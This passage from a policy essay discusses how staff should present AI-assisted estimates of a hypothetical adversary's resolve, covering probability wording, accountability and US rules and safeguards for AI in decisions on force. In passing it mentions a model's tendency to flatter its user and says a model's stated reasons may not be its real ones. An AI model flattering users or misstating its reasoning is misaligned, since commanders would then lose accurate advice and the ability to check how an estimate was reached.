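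A briefing on Corvia should be harder to misread. Suppose the staff have corrected the triple-counted report of the mobilisation, so that they and the model both put Corvia's resolve at 44 per cent. Ship-position data then indicate that Corvia's tankers have begun the long detour. The top of the page might look like this:

| | Staff | Model (range over 15 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| **Intent:** Corvia stops, diverts or fires on at least five ships by 30 June if the island signs | 60% | 70% (62–78%) |
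| **Intent:** the same, if the island doesn't sign | 10% | 25% (12–41%) |
| **Resolve:** Corvia is still stopping ships after 30 days of escorts | 72% | 82% (74–88%) |
| **Evidence that moved the estimate of resolve most** | Detour, with a 10% chance of a false report | Detour, taken as true |

The last row shows why the two figures for resolve differ. The model treated the detour as certain, while the staff allowed for false position data. An average of 77 per cent would hide that difference, so it should appear below the separate figures, if at all. In this case, asking whether Corvia could have falsified the data is more useful to the commander than averaging. If Corvia could have, the staff's 72 per cent is the better figure.

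The briefing should then cover the missing evidence. The staff have no radar images of the longer route and no reporting from inside the president's office. They don't know whether the exporters are paying for the detour themselves. For each item, the briefing should also state whether analysts looked for it and found nothing or had no means of looking.

The strongest dissent deserves its own paragraph, preferably in the dissenter's words. Suppose a former attaché to Corvia believes that the government is secretly compensating the exporters. That would make the detour easier for a bluffing Corvia to order, so the attaché puts the chance that it would do so at 30 per cent instead of 10. This lowers the estimate of resolve to 57 per cent, below the 62.5 per cent threshold in Fearon's bargaining example, so the attaché's argument could change the policy.

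The page should end with what would change the estimate. If radar satellites find the tankers on the longer route, the staff's figure rises to 82 per cent. If they find them on the usual route, the detour was a fake and the figure falls to about 26 per cent. One satellite pass is therefore more useful than another hundred runs of the model. It wouldn't settle the dissent, however, because the attaché's estimate would move only to 61 per cent. To settle it, the staff need to find out who is paying the exporters.

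### Words, numbers and ranges

Many officials would rather read "likely" than "72 per cent", but readers disagree widely about what such words mean. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to produce it, wrote in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. His colleagues had all agreed to the phrase, but the probabilities they had in mind ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the Bay of Pigs invasion a "fair chance" of success. The officer who drafted the assessment later said he had meant odds of three to one against.

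American intelligence agencies now use a standard scale, in which "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent and "very likely" means 80 to 95. Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested it on 924 people in *Verbal Probabilities* (2019). Without the scale, readers' interpretations matched the official meaning 32 per cent of the time. Printing the range in brackets after each phrase raised this to 66 per cent, while a table that readers had to click on made little difference.

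Even a reader who knows the scale would lose information if the Corvia estimates were given only in words. The staff's 72 per cent and the attaché's 57 are both "likely", although they support different policies. The model's 82 is "very likely", which makes its 10-point difference from the staff's estimate look more important than the attaché's 15-point difference.

In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser found that national security professionals who read numerical estimates were less willing to support risky action and more interested in gathering information, contrary to the common fear that precise figures make officials reckless. But when the professionals had to produce the numbers themselves, they became more overconfident, especially those who were least accurate. That overconfidence is a reason to score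 the people who write the estimates, though it doesn't seem a good reason to hide the figures from the minister.

The wording of a probability can also matter. Probasco and colleagues compare "there is a 90% chance of an uprising" with a statement that unrest followed in 90 per cent of past cases with the same indicators. They prefer the second because it describes a record and leaves the prediction to the reader. The statement should also give the number of cases, because if there were only ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 98 per cent. A language model's 82 per cent doesn't come from a count of cases, but the staff can supply a count from their trial, for example: "Of 42 events that this model rated about 80 per cent likely, 31 happened, all of them on short-term questions."

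Wording also affects how much people trust a model. Steyvers and colleagues, who found that longer explanations raised readers' confidence, also rewrote the explanations so that their tone matched the model's confidence. Readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, the study used general knowledge questions, and the method depends on the model's confidence being a fairly reliable sign of whether it is right, which nobody has shown for judgments of resolve.

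CETaS recommended presenting technical information to senior officials in layers, so that a minister sees a short statement and can ask for more. It also proposed brief, optional sessions with an expert just before major decisions that rest on AI-assisted intelligence. In a session on Corvia, the expert could explain why a narrow range of results over 15 runs doesn't make the model right.

### Who answers for the judgement

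The commander is responsible for the assessment that goes to the government, including the choice of question and the decision to rely on a model. The analyst answers to the commander for tracing the sources and for the likelihoods behind the estimate. Neither can be responsible for developers' choices that nobody told them about. Developers decide what a model learns from, how readily it agrees with its user, and how cautious its estimates are. They can be responsible for disclosing a known tendency to flatter and for announcing changes to the model, though not for knowing Corvia's intentions.

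*Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) uses the term "integrators" for the people who fit an AI system into an organisation's existing software and procedures. An integrator might decide whether three reports from one port official appear on the screen as three items or one. When something goes wrong, people usually blame a design fault or a user's error and overlook the integrator's decision.

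Blame is especially hard to assign when the advice concerns war. Müller and colleagues compare this problem with cryptography. In 1942, American codebreakers confirmed that Japan planned to attack Midway partly because Japanese officers kept using the same codeword for the island. A government can discover that its code is broken once the enemy acts on what it has read. But if a government attacks Corvia first because a system misread its troop movements, nobody can observe whether peace would have lasted without the attack. Investigators would have to judge how people reached the decision, using the prompts, the model version, the sources and everyone's first estimates. The staff should save these every time, even when the crisis ends well.

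Renic worries that AI will encourage leaders to treat the use of force as a technical problem. Success in war has no universal measure. For Ukraine it could mean recovering Crimea, recovering the land lost since 2022, or surviving as an independent state. A model can estimate the chance of each, but the government has to decide which is worth a war. Renic's point applies to Corvia, because a minister who says "the model gave it 82 per cent" has not explained why the agreement with the island justifies the risk.

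### Official rules

Most American rules on AI and force concern weapons. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The policy dates from 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons, so it does not cover a model that estimates resolve, however much the estimate influences a decision to fight.

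*AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends that the Pentagon extend the directive to decision support. The memo calls for one named person in the chain of command to be accountable for each engagement in which AI helps to choose targets or recommends lethal force. It also calls for legal reviews and readable records of a model's reasoning. The same idea of accountability would work for an assessment of Corvia, though that is not an engagement, if one officer had to sign it. The reasoning records would have to be used carefully, since a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

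The White House memorandum required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by the end of September 2026, so the 2023 wording may no longer be current. The memorandum also ordered standard testing methods and a new policy on AI in national security systems. Its clause keeping commanders and agency heads accountable concerns civil liberties, privacy, censorship and ideological bias, and doesn't set a standard for judging an adversary.

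The memorandum also rescinded the Biden administration's National Security Memorandum 25 and its associated guidance. That 2024 guidance had barred agencies from removing humans from steps critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, so it covered advice to the president as well as the launch. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had also affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but that was a political statement, not a treaty.

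Congress may put part of this into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the main provisions of the draft 2027 defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The draft would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though not for nuclear targeting. Systems would have to allow human intervention and record how they selected targets, and the Pentagon would keep a central file of failures and near misses. The draft would also have the Pentagon's operational testing office test systems against adversaries that adapt, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

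On 8 December 2026 the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on the Senate and House versions. Both chambers still had to pass it, and the president had to sign it. Negotiators can change or drop a committee's provisions, so the June draft is not a reliable guide to the final law.

### Safeguards a commander can order

CSET recommends five safeguards that don't depend on Congress. They come from analysis and existing military practice. CSET wrote them mainly for commanders running operations, so they need some adapting for strategists judging an adversary's resolve.

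A commander should first set the conditions for using a system and be ready to withdraw it. The allied general might allow the model's estimate of resolve into briefings while its sources are reliable, and stop using it if Corvia starts falsifying ship positions. CSET also wants operators to train on the system's limits, and those involved in lethal operations to take formal examinations. A suitable examination for the Corvia case would use a file with planted errors.

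Units should also go through regular certification, because their people, their software and the adversary all change. The weekly questions would supply much of the evidence. CSET also suggests sharing performance data with data scientists and operations analysts. Each unit would have a responsible AI officer, similar to the weapons safety officers many units already have. That officer needs enough standing to tell a general that the model has failed its retest.

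Finally, units should document the system's flaws and users' mistakes. Probasco and colleagues suggest publishing some of these reports, partly because a habit of openness might help rivals explain an AI failure that could look like aggression. Incidents are hard to recognise in judgements of resolve because a wrong estimate may never come to light. The officer should therefore also record faults in the process, such as a source that the model counted three times, even if the final figure was right.
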